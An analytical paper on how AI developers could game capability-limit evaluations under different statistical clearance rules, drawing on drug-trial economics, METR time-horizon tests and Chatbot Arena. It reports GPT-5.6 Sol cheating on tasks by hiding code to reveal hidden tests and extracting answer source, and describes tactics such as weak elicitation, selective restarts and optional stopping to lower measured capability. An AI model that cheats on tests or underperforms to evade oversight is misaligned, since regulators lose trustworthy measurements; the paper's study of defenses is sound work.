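When a developer is moderately unsure of its system's horizon, it tests more under the upper-bound rule, because the horizon may be close enough to the limit for extra precision to be valuable. Under the lower-bound rule, it tests less, stopping at 17 tasks. That gives it a 97% chance of clearance, even though the developer sees only an 84% probability that the system is under the limit. A very large test would lower the chance of clearance to 84%, because it would expose the system if it were over the limit. The normal model is crude for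 a test of only 17 tasks, but the reason for stopping there is sound.

In the last row, only the upper-bound rule gives the developer a reason to pay for more than the minimum amount of testing. Under the point-estimate rule, the developer's chance of clearance stays at 50% however much it spends. This is a serious weakness in the point-estimate rule, because the regulator would learn the most from testing by a developer that does not know which side of the limit its system is on.

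These results depend on the developer valuing a false clearance as much as a correct one. Kunzmann, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *A review of Bayesian perspectives on sample size derivation for confirmatory trials*, separate the two for drug trials by defining the probability of success as the chance that a trial succeeds and the drug has a worthwhile effect. No trial can raise this probability above the company's prior probability that the drug has such an effect. They note that a company with a short-term outlook might care only about passing, whether or not the drug works, whereas one worried about having to withdraw the drug later would count only correct successes. An AI developer that expected a regulator to re-examine its system after release would have similar reasons to value a false clearance less than a correct one.

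Their worked example also shows that an unsure sponsor tests more when the reward is larger. The sponsor believes there is an 86% chance that its treatment has a worthwhile effect, but does not know how large the effect is. If a correct success is worth 1,732 times the cost of a patient, the best trial has 218 patients. If the reward is nearly doubled, to about 3,333 times that cost, the best trial has 329 patients, about 50% more.

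A public body would choose differently even with the same information. *Optimizing Trial Designs for Targeted Therapies* (Ondra, Jobjörnsson and colleagues, 2016) compares a drug's sponsor with a public health authority that pays the same trial costs. The sponsor's revenue depends on the effect observed in the trial, while the authority's benefit depends on the drug's actual effect and can be negative. As a result, only the authority considers the risk of a false approval when designing the trial.

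Risk aversion can lead a developer to buy more testing or less. Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, model companies that know only the odds that their product is effective and may be risk-averse. Their trials have a fixed cost, so a company decides only whether to take part, not how much to test. One of their standard forms of risk aversion, logarithmic utility, can be added to the worked example by assuming that the developer's existing wealth equals its stake. Under the upper-bound rule, a developer that knows its horizon is 4 hours then buys about 910 tasks instead of 860, as insurance against an unlucky result. If it knows its horizon is 7 hours 44 minutes, it buys about 30 instead of 60, because it will probably lose the money it spends on testing.

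An unsure developer can also run a private pilot before committing to a formal test. Drug companies use mid-stage trials this way. *Awareness and use of quantitative decision-making methods in pharmaceutical development* (2022) describes a cancer trial that could end in a decision to continue, stop or consider further. Including the third option allowed a considerably smaller trial than a simple choice between continuing and stopping, but led to fewer clear decisions either way. Suppose an AI developer thinks its system is equally likely to have a horizon of 4 or 16 hours. If a pilot pointed to 4 hours, that would justify a formal test of about 860 tasks under the upper-bound rule. If it pointed to 16 hours, the developer would save most of that expense, and the regulator might never see the pilot's evidence.

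## When developers accept classification or test as little as allowed

A developer first decides whether to have its system tested at all, and the consequences of not testing depend on the rule. Under the upper-bound rule, an untested system stays classified because there is no upper bound to show that it falls below the limit. The lower-bound rule has the opposite default, since the regulator cannot classify a system without a lower bound above the limit. Every developer under that rule therefore does best to avoid testing unless the law requires it. A statute with a point-estimate rule would have to specify the default. The examples below assume that a system stays classified until a test clears it.

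### What keeps a bad product out of the test

A developer whose system is over the limit might still test it and hope for a lucky result. The economist Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, worked out when a company in that position would stay away. His basic model resembles that of Hossain and colleagues, but the size of the trial is fixed, so a company that knows how good its product is decides only whether to run one. It pays before it sees any data, and it profits from approval even if the product is bad. If A is the product's chance of passing, b the profit from approval and c the cost of the trial, the company gains from a trial on average only if

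A × b > c

The regulator can therefore keep bad products out by holding their chance of approval below c/b. A borderline product passes with a probability equal to the test's significance level, and anything worse passes less often. Setting the significance level at c/b therefore deters every company with a bad product, while a company with a good one still gains from a trial. In this theory, the conventional 5% level is right only when a trial costs a twentieth of the profit from approval.

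If the limit is a time horizon of 8 hours, a system whose true horizon is exactly 8 hours has a 5% chance of clearance under the upper-bound rule, 50% under the point-estimate rule and 95% under the lower-bound rule. To deter every developer whose system is over the limit from testing, a test would have to cost at least that percentage of the stake.

Tetenov argues that a regulator should deter all bad products because the supply of bad ideas is almost unlimited, and a regulator that does not know the mix of good and bad proposals should guard against the worst case. If the regulator expected some good proposals, it would set a looser test and tolerate a few slightly bad products to approve more good ones. It could not easily check its expectations, because the companies that the test deters never submit proposals. The argument is weaker for AI, since few developers can build a system near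 an 8-hour limit, although each could submit several versions.

A company that is unsure of its product can also be deterred, but only under extra conditions. In one of Tetenov's examples, a company sees a 90% chance that its product is harmful and would earn nothing if approved, and a 10% chance that it is a great success worth 20 times the cost of the trial. The trial is profitable on average for the company, even though the regulator should expect harm from it.

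### How strict a test has to be for drugs

The ratio of cost to profit varies a great deal between products. Tetenov (2017), in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, estimated it for the large final trials that precede drug approval. These cost $119.2 million on average, and he put the profit from an average approved drug at $802 million, so a significance level of 14.9% would be strict enough to deter a company with an ineffective drug. Drugs in the top tenth by sales earn about 5.5 times as much, which lowers the deterrent level to 2.7%. A single test at the 5% level would therefore deter a company with an ineffective drug of average value, but not one that expected top-tenth sales. (The $802 million is really the average cost of developing an approved drug, which an earlier study found to be close to average profits.)

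Hossain and colleagues describe the same decision with a participation threshold, the effectiveness below which a company does not run a trial. As the regulator loosens the significance level, the threshold falls and weaker drugs enter. At one critical level, the threshold equals the baseline that drugs have to beat, so all the better drugs enter and no worse ones do. A looser level also lets in some worse drugs. A stricter level keeps out some better drugs and has no benefit in their model, because the critical level already prevents all false approvals.

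The critical level, a form of Tetenov's ratio, is the cost of the smallest trial allowed, including fixed costs, divided by revenue. It uses the smallest trial because a drug exactly at the baseline has the same chance of passing however many patients the company enrols, so the company would enrol as few as it could. For cardiovascular drugs, the median fixed cost of $141 million is about 4% of the median revenue, and Hossain and colleagues find that the conventional 5% level is close to the critical level for a drug with typical revenue. For a cancer drug that would earn about $5 billion, the critical level is between 10% and 20%, so a 5% test may discourage companies from developing effective drugs with modest sales.

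A regulator could easily misread the effect of loosening a standard. In one simulation, many drugs are only slightly better than the baseline. When the regulator loosens the standard, companies start to submit these drugs, which often fail, so a larger share of the good drugs tested fail. The regulator still misses fewer good drugs overall, because under the stricter standard companies would not have submitted the ones that now fail.

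Their fixed costs include research and development, which assumes that a company decides at the same time whether to develop a drug and whether to test it. An AI developer that has already built its system cannot recover what it spent, so only the cost of the test can deter it from testing.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* shows how much the incentive can change with the standard of proof. In its example, a company spends $50 million on trials of a placebo, hoping for an approval worth $10 billion. On average, the company loses $44 million if approval requires success in two separate trials, breaks even if it requires success in one trial with a stricter significance level, and gains $444 million if success in either of two trials is enough.

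### A 20-task test of a 16-hour system

Suppose a system has a true horizon of 16 hours, one doubling over the hypothetical 8-hour limit. Suppose also that the law requires at least 20 tasks, each task costs $5,000, and clearance is worth $100 million. Clearance is therefore worth as much as 20,000 tasks, as in the earlier examples. The developer knows its system is over the limit, so it buys the minimum test for $100,000. With 20 tasks, the standard error is about 1.6 doublings.

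| | Upper-bound rule | Point-estimate rule | Lower-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of clearance | 1.2% | 27% | 85% |
| Average return on the $100,000 test | $1.2 million | $27 million | $85 million |
| Smallest minimum test that would deter this developer | 62 tasks ($310,000) | about 260 tasks ($1.3 million) | about 640 tasks ($3.2 million) |
| Smallest minimum test that would deter every developer over the limit | 1,000 tasks ($5 million) | 10,000 tasks ($50 million) | 19,000 tasks ($95 million) |

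The minimum test is worth paying for under all three rules. Even under the upper-bound rule, the developer can expect to get back about 12 times what it pays. The test would stop being worthwhile only if the chance of clearance were below 0.1%, which is the test's cost divided by the stake. The normal model is crude for a test this small, but it would have to overstate the chance of clearance by a factor of about 12 to change the conclusion.

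With a minimum test of 20 tasks, the participation threshold, meaning the true horizon above which a developer would skip testing, is far above the limit. If the standard error were the same for every system, the threshold would be about 40 hours under the upper-bound rule and about 250 hours under the point-estimate rule. In a real test it would probably be lower, because a system that solved every task would have no measurable horizon. Even so, such a small minimum test deters almost no developer whose system is moderately over the limit.

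Because of these developers, a larger share of cleared systems are truly over the limit. Suppose, as before, that nine in ten systems have true horizons of 16 hours and the rest have true horizons of 4 hours. When every developer used 200 tasks, about 0.2% of the systems cleared under the upper-bound rule were over the limit, compared with about 19% under the point-estimate rule. If each developer instead chooses the test that suits it best, the developers of 16-hour systems use 20 tasks and the others use hundreds. The shares then rise to about 10% under the upper-bound rule and about 71% under the point-estimate rule.

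A regulator could respond by making small tests harder to pass. In Tetenov's model, deterrence still works when companies choose the size of their trials if the significance level is tied to what each company spends. In this example, a 20-task test would need a significance level of 0.1% and a 200-task test a level of 1%. The usual 5% would be strict enough only for a test of 1,000 tasks or more. The regulator would have to know the stake, which a developer has reason to understate because a smaller stake would justify a looser test.

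Time-horizon limits also differ from drug approval in a way that weakens deterrence. Tetenov assumes that a product the regulator considers better is worth at least as much to the company. Hossain and colleagues add that an ineffective drug would rarely become a bestseller, because doctors and patients would find out. But AI systems over the limit are probably worth more to their developers, since customers are likely to pay more for a system that can complete longer tasks. With a 20-task test under the point-estimate rule, a 16-hour system is a little over half as likely to be cleared as a system at exactly 8 hours. If clearance were worth 1.9 times as much for the 16-hour system, its developer would gain as much from trying as the 8-hour system's developer. Under the upper-bound rule, it would have to be worth 4.3 times as much.

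High testing costs alone would be a poor way to screen AI systems. Tetenov shows that if good products are worth more to their makers than bad ones, a regulator could in principle ignore the data and approve anyone who spent enough on a trial. But if the AI systems furthest over the limit were worth the most, their developers would be the most willing to pay.

### When the answer costs more than the duties

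A developer may also decline to test a system that is truly under the limit. This happens when every permitted test costs more than the developer can expect to gain from clearance, including from avoiding the duties that come with classification. The next table shows the stake below which a developer that knows its system's horizon accepts classification under the upper-bound rule, with tasks still at $5,000 each.

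| True horizon | 20-task minimum | 1,000-task minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 h | below $0.65 million | below $5 million |
| 6 h 44 min | below $1.5 million | below $17 million |
| 7 h 44 min | below $1.9 million | below $65 million |
| 16 h | below $8.5 million | at any realistic stake |

With a 20-task minimum, almost any developer with a commercially important system takes the test. A 1,000-task minimum keeps out the 16-hour system, but it leads some developers to accept classification for systems the law was meant to allow. The developer of the 6-hour-44-minute system, for example, accepts classification if clearance is worth less than $17 million. Under the point-estimate rule, a system truly under the limit always has at least an even chance of clearance, so its developer accepts classification only if the test costs more than half of what clearance is worth.

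The closer a system is to the limit, the more testing it takes to settle its classification. Under the upper-bound rule, a developer needs (zσ/d)² tasks for an even chance of clearance, where d is the margin, so halving the margin quadruples the number of tasks. A 4-hour system needs about 140 tasks, and a system at 6 hours 44 minutes needs about 2,200. A developer that is losing sales during the extra testing may prefer to release the system as classified and keep testing afterwards.

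Clearance may be worth less to a developer that already complies with the duties for another product, because applying its existing safeguards to one more system costs less than building them.

### Higher categories that AI developers chose themselves

AI developers have placed several models in a stricter category because they could not rule out that the models belonged there. These decisions show that some companies use upper-bound reasoning in their own policies. The decisions are weaker evidence about incentives under a law, because they concern weapons and cyberattacks rather than time horizons, and because the companies choose both the categories and the duties. The companies publish their reasons but not what it would have cost to settle the question. A company that chose the less strict category despite similar doubts would have had little reason to announce it, so the published cases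 probably overstate how common such caution is.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger protections. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the protections, but that the model had done clearly better than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on key tests and it could not rule out the need. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been far enough below the threshold for the ordinary protections.

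Anthropic also noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, as the formula for test size would predict. It released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter protections while it continued the evaluation, and reserved the right to return to the ordinary ones. It said it acted early to have the protections ready before they were required and to start improving them. It expected the filters that block dangerous requests to moderately increase the computing needed and to block some legitimate requests by mistake. Anthropic had decided to prepare the protections before it released the model, so it had probably already spent some of the money they required. All of this is consistent with a developer that finds the duties cheaper than the testing needed to determine the model's status, but it is equally consistent with caution.

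OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a "High" capability level and a "Critical" level above it. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry. It had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the safeguards included refusing suspicious prompts and flagging risky requests for expert review. OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5 in August, again without definitive evidence. A new model is usually more capable than the last, so a developer that could not rule out High capability in one model has little reason to pay for tests to rule it out in the next.

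OpenAI's classification of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026, comes closest to a formal decision rule. The company tested the model on professional-level hacking puzzles, on finding and exploiting flaws in web applications, and on multi-step attacks against a simulated network. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes strong results on all three as necessary but not sufficient for High capability in cybersecurity. Earlier models had missed at least one threshold, and OpenAI kept them below High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI treated it as High even though the tests could not show that it was. As under the upper-bound rule, the lower classification is the one that requires proof. OpenAI treats refusals in its biology tests similarly, counting them as successes so that they do not hide what the model can do.

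However, the system card does not describe a confidence bound. OpenAI had kept the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, below High because its performance was not consistent enough. On the web-application benchmark, which OpenAI uses to measure consistency, that model scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three runs out of 102. Sampling error alone could explain a difference that small, although other evidence went into the decision. Public statements could also easily omit the uncertainty. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-5.3-Codex on X as the company's first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity.

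OpenAI kept testing GPT-6 Astra after announcing in August 2026 that it could not rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra did meet the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later it released the model with stronger protections, described in its *Safety overview* (2026). Developers can therefore keep testing after a precautionary classification, and further tests can either confirm the stricter category or remove it.

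The protections also affect ordinary users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the protections may wrongly flag legitimate activity as misuse and slow, pause or stop a task, even one unrelated to cybersecurity. Long-running tasks are among those at risk, and for customers who build on the model through OpenAI's API, a flagged task stops. If a time-horizon law imposed similar protections, the interruptions would most affect developers whose customers use AI systems for long tasks, giving them more reason to seek clearance.

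## What counts as more testing: tasks, repeat runs and the reported interval

Under the upper-bound rule, a larger test benefits a developer because it narrows the confidence interval and moves the working limit closer to 8 hours. But the regulator sees only the interval that the tester reports, and a developer can narrow that interval without learning much more about its system by rerunning the same tasks, adding nearly identical ones, or choosing the statistical method that gives the lowest upper bound. The formulas so far avoid this problem by defining n as the number of effectively independent tasks, but a statute would have to specify how to count them.

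### Three sources of error

The variance of a measurement is the square of its standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the variance of an AI model's average test score into a part that comes from the choice of questions and a part that comes from randomness in the answers. A similar split works as an approximation for time horizons, with one extra term for errors that all the tasks share. With n independent tasks and k runs of each,

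s² = (T + R/k)/n + h²

T is the variation between tasks. A system may complete one eight-hour task easily and be unable to complete another. R is the variation between runs of the same task, which occurs because AI models generate their output partly at random. The last term, h, is the typical size of the shared error. Repeat runs reduce only R/k, new tasks reduce the whole first term, and neither reduces h.

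Human completion times are one source of shared error. Nguyen and Fithian's figure of 29% of tasks without a valid measured time understates the problem for a limit of several hours, because most of the longest tasks lack one. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. It later found that about 80% of its experts' estimates were within a factor of four of a task's "true" length. Independent errors would partly cancel out over many tasks, but not errors from a tendency to overestimate long tasks or from the wrong averaging convention. METR notes that using the arithmetic mean of people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%, or 0.32 doublings.

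The choice of tasks can also produce shared error. If every task is self-contained and scorable by a program, adding more tasks of the same kind does not measure how the system handles work that is neither.

Shared error matters more as the test grows. Suppose h is 0.3 doublings and the reported interval leaves it out. Under the upper-bound rule, a system exactly at the hypothetical 8-hour limit should have a 5% chance of clearance. Its chance is instead about 8% with 200 tasks and about 26% with 3,200, because adding tasks shrinks the guard band but not the shared error. The 5% ceiling is therefore least reliable for developers that run the most tasks. The 8% and 26% figures average over the possible values of the shared error. In practice, one value would affect every system that took the same test.

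### What repeat runs are worth

Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same task, which equals T/(T + R). If ρ is zero, each run provides as much information as a new task. If ρ is 1, the system always gets the same result on a task and a second run adds nothing. In general, k runs of a task are worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. A tester who treated them as ten independent runs would understate the variance by a factor of 5.5, so the interval would be too narrow by the square root of 5.5, or about 2.3. Even an unlimited number of repeats would be worth only two independent runs.

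The next table shows how this mistake would affect clearance under the upper-bound rule. It uses the earlier σ of 7.2 doublings as the single-run value and leaves out shared error.

| Test | Reported s | Actual s | Working limit | Chance of clearing an 8-hour system | Chance of clearing a 10-hour system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 tasks, one run each | 0.51 | 0.51 | 4.5 h | 5% | 1.1% |
| 200 tasks, ten runs each, allowing for correlation | 0.38 | 0.38 | 5.2 h | 5% | 0.6% |
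| 200 tasks, ten runs each, treated as independent | 0.16 | 0.38 | 6.7 h | 24% | 6% |

The repeats improve the measurement, and a developer deserves credit for the increase from 4.5 to 5.2 hours. The further increase to 6.7 hours comes entirely from miscounting.

A correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task is plausible for METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the runs were independent, an AI system would have succeeded every time or failed every time on about 60% of the tasks it attempted. The actual share was 83%. GPT-5's results on tasks near its own horizon also suggest that runs are correlated, since only about a third of those tasks had mixed results. If each run of a mixed task were a coin toss, the correlation would be two-thirds, and METR's six runs per task would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent runs.

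METR avoids this mistake in its interval by resampling whole families of tasks before it resamples runs. When Nguyen and Fithian call independence "certainly wrong", they are criticizing the model behind the fitted curve. Their own model gives less weight to tasks with many runs because those runs carry redundant information.

The first few repeats are usually worth buying. In an example of Miller's in which the questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third, and asking it six times reduces it by five-ninths. The most that repeats could ever achieve is two-thirds. The best number also depends on prices, since a new task needs someone to write it and someone to time people on it. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

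k = √((1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a new task/cost of a run)

With a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task, a developer should run each task five times if a new task costs 25 times as much as a run, and ten times if it costs 100 times as much. A developer that has used every available task may still want more repeats, but going from ten runs per task to 100 only raises the equivalent number of independent runs per task from 1.8 to just under 2.

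Repeats can be more valuable when the aim is to compare two models. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many tests that randomness in the answers usually added more noise than differences between questions. This finding applies to the gap between two models' scores on the same questions, where much of the variation between questions cancels out because similar models find the same ones hard. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over many answers reduced the standard error of that gap from 4% to between 1% and 2%. Without question-by-question comparison, it fell only from 6% to 4%. A time-horizon limit compares one system with a fixed number of hours, so the variation between questions doesn't cancel out. Repeats would deserve more credit under a rule that compared a new system with one the regulator had already classified, using the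 same tasks for both.

### Narrower intervals from similar tasks and convenient methods

Tasks can be nearly as redundant as repeat runs, so the number of questions alone is a poor guide to a test's precision. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests whose questions come in related groups, first treating every question as independent and then correcting for the grouping. On DROP, which asks several questions about each passage of text, the correction tripled the standard error, so nine questions gave about as much information as one independent question. The correction nearly doubled the standard error on MGSM, which translates each mathematics problem into several languages, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

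METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families of between one and 20 tasks. If the tasks in each family were perfectly redundant, an interval that treated all 228 as independent would be about 1.7 times too narrow. METR avoids most of this error by resampling whole families. When fitting the curve, METR also divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

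That weighting would offer less protection if a developer could propose tasks. A hundred versions of a task that the system always fails would still count as much as ten unrelated failures and lower the estimate. Resampling by family would stop those versions from falsely narrowing the interval, but it would not undo the drop in the estimate.

A developer can also influence the reported interval through its choice of method. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares Miller's correction for related questions with a mixed-effects model, which estimates a single degree of similarity for all groups. That estimate is only an approximation if some groups are highly redundant and others are not, and the paper recommends checking one method against the other. Both methods are defensible, so a developer that saw both results before choosing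 could report the narrower interval.

The choice of curve can matter even more. Reasonable alternatives lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%, or 0.62 doublings, which is more than the historical standard error. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the curve that best predicted results on tasks not used to fit it was one in which success falls equally steeply with task length for every AI system. That curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over 8 hours, compared with 12 hours for METR's standard curve, so a developer could argue for the lower figure in good faith.

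Running the test also involves decisions that affect the result. METR often has to restart runs because the software fails or a task needs fixing, and human reviewers rescore runs in which they suspect cheating. These steps are necessary, but a developer that controlled them could restart only the runs it disliked. It would need to restart only a few, because METR's earlier set had just 14 tasks between one and four hours, and their topics were public, according to *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous author shash42. The post is about developers that want a high horizon, but one seeking clearance could use the same information to weaken its system on just those topics.

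### How the treatment of cheating changed GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon

METR (2026) calculated three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from one set of runs. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. In one case the model revealed information about the hidden tests through code it hid in its intermediate submissions, and in another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. The next table applies two rules to the results, with hypothetical limits of 8 and 50 hours.

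| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | 8-hour limit, lower-bound rule | 50-hour limit, upper-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h | cleared | cleared |
| Discard the run | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h | classified | classified |
| Count as success | over 270 h | not given | cannot be determined | classified |

The 5-to-40-hour interval implies a standard error of about 0.77 doublings. Counting the same runs as successes moves the estimate by at least 4.6 doublings, six times the standard error. The regulator could not have learned which figure to use from any realistic number of extra tasks.

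Each treatment has a defect. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task properly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that were most informative, which is why that interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied partly on OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend when it judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

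Under METR's standard method, every cheating attempt that reviewers catch lowers the measured horizon. With a horizon limit, a developer seeking clearance would therefore have less reason to train its model not to cheat before the test. METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. A regulator could reduce the problem by fixing the exploited flaw and rerunning the task, as long as it did so for every system.

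### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, for example by giving it suitable tools, clear prompts and enough computing time. Poor elicitation makes a system's measured horizon lower than its true one, and the standard error does not reflect the difference. METR uses a small set of practice tasks to choose the supporting software before the main test, and checks afterwards that the model had a large enough budget.

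The supporting software can measurably change a result even when nobody is trying to lower it. When METR moved to a new testing system, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly better in the old one. The estimate for o3 was 94 minutes in the old system and 78 minutes in the new one.

Weak elicitation can reverse the earlier result that a developer would normally run the smallest test allowed when it knows its system is over the limit. Suppose a system has a true horizon of 12 hours, but weak elicitation makes it perform like a 6-hour system. Under the upper-bound rule with an 8-hour limit, its chance of clearance is about 20% with 200 tasks, 52% with 860 and 95% with 3,200. The developer now has a reason to run a large test, and the regulator would receive a narrow interval around 6 hours. A large penalty for uncertainty doesn't prevent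 this, because the developer can shrink the penalty by running more tasks.

### Trying again until the system passes

A system whose true horizon is exactly 8 hours has a 5% chance of clearance each time it takes a test under the upper-bound rule. If the developer can take ten separate tests on fresh tasks and submit the best result, the chance of at least one clearance is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A system further over the limit is less likely to pass each attempt, but retesting can still be worth the money. The 16-hour system has a 1.2% chance of passing the 20-task test described earlier. Ten attempts cost $1 million and raise its chance of passing at least once to about 11%, while clearance is worth $100 million. Under the point-estimate rule, its chance is better than 95% with ten attempts, and under the lower-bound rule it is about 98% with two.

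If all ten attempts use the same tasks, they share the error that comes from task choice, so retesting helps less. With a correlation of 0.5 between runs and one run per task in each attempt, a system exactly at the limit has about a 25% chance of at least one lucky result, compared with 40% if each attempt uses fresh tasks. Fresh tasks make each measurement more informative, but they also give a developer that reports selectively a better chance of a lucky result.

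A developer can gain a similar advantage within a single test. Suppose it buys tasks in ten equal batches, calculates the upper bound after each and stops as soon as the bound falls below 8 hours. With this optional stopping, a system exactly at the limit has about a 17% chance of clearance. With no limit on the number of tasks, such a system would be certain to pass eventually, though perhaps only after an impractical number. Each interval would be correct if the developer had fixed that number of tasks in advance.

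### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented dispute over this kind of selection in AI testing concerns Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public leaderboard where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into scores. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model and then published a score for only one. They counted 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten that Google tested in the same period. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company that also submitted models to the site.

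They entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, without telling the site, to see whether multiple submissions alone could help. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but ordinary noise is enough to inflate a company's published score if the company can choose which score to publish. The copies' intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points. With that much noise, the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points too high.

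The size of the effect on the real leaderboard is less certain. The paper is inconsistent about its simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differed. Its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and found that this gain would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. More votes per test reduce the noise, so a smaller figure is not surprising.

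For a time-horizon limit, a developer would select the lowest result instead of the highest. If it measured a system with an 8-hour time horizon ten times, using 200 fresh tasks each time, the lowest estimate would average about 4.6 hours, just above the working limit of 4.5 hours for a test of that size.

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and forbid companies to withdraw them. They also proposed a public limit on private versions, such as three per company at a time. Arena first defended its policy by saying that it published a score only for the model a company released. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, pointed out that this did not address the problem, because companies could still release only their highest-scoring version.

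Arena has since adopted a different remedy. Under the policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026, companies may still test several private versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version before its test ends. But if a model collected votes before its release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. For early releases on the site, the company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Once Arena starts testing a public model, it completes the test and publishes the score.

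Fresh data removes the selection bias from the final score, even if nobody knows how many private tests came before. A regulator could therefore base clearance only on a confirmatory test with new tasks. An 8-hour system that had come through ten private tests would then be back to a 5% chance of being cleared. But new tasks cost more than new Arena votes, which users provide free, because someone has to write each task and measure how long it takes a person.

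### Registration, fixed analysis and continuous checking

Registration would require a developer to notify the regulator of every official test before it began. The entry would identify the exact version of the system, the tasks, the number of runs, the supporting software and the computing budget. It would also cover restarts, so the developer could not present an abandoned test as a technical failure. If the regulator knew that a developer planned ten tests, it could use a 0.5% error rate for each instead of 5%, which would keep the total risk of error below 5% for a system at the limit. The multiplier z would rise from 1.645 to 2.576, making the guard band 57% wider.

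Registration would not have to cover a developer's private pilots on its own tasks, because luck in a pilot does not carry over to an official test on tasks the developer has never seen. A pilot may help the developer choose a version that is truly less capable, and the limit should encourage that choice.

Current arrangements fall short of such a register. METR publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it considers reliable, but it lacks the capacity to test every model and warns readers not to treat its list as complete. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement. It did not change its conclusions at OpenAI's request, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR cautions against treating the evaluation as formal oversight. Under a register, the developer would have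 to give up the right to block conclusions before the test began.

The regulator would also need to choose the curve, the method for calculating the interval, the grouping of related tasks and the treatment of cheating before anyone saw the results. Fixing these choices in advance can preserve a mistake. In March 2026, METR corrected a fitting error that had inflated the horizons of recent models, and the correction lowered some by up to 20%. A regulator could allow corrections but apply them to every system tested with the same method, even when a developer would rather keep the old result.

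A more technical remedy for optional stopping is the e-process, a running measure of evidence against a claim. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026) use it in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* to study companies that can watch the evidence accumulate and stop when they choose, though their main subject is contracts that pay more for stronger evidence. If the claim is true, the average value of the e-process cannot exceed 1, whatever rule the company uses to decide when to stop. Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the e-process ever reaches a given level. For a level of 20, that chance is at most 5%, however often the company looks.

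For a time-horizon limit, the claim would be that the system is at or over 8 hours, and the regulator would clear the system once the evidence against that claim reached 20. In the normal model used so far, if m is the estimated margin in doublings after n tasks, a suitable measure is

exp(λnm − λ²σ²n/2)

Here λ is a positive number that the developer chooses in advance, which sets the test size at which the method works best. At that size, the rule is equivalent to an upper bound with a multiplier of 2.45 instead of 1.645, so the developer would need about 2.2 times as many tasks to keep the same working limit. At a quarter of that size or four times it, the multiplier is 3.06.

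In return, a developer whose system is well under the limit can stop early. With λ chosen to suit a 4-hour system, that system's developer would need about 310 tasks on average, compared with the 860 it would choose if it had to fix the number in advance. The system would be certain to pass eventually if testing could continue for as long as necessary. A 16-hour system tested with the same λ would have at most a 1 in 8,000 chance of ever passing.

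These figures assume independent tasks, a known σ and no shared error. A real version would have to use a fitted curve instead of a simple average. It would also need enough tasks, and the average of 310 tasks is already more than METR's whole set.

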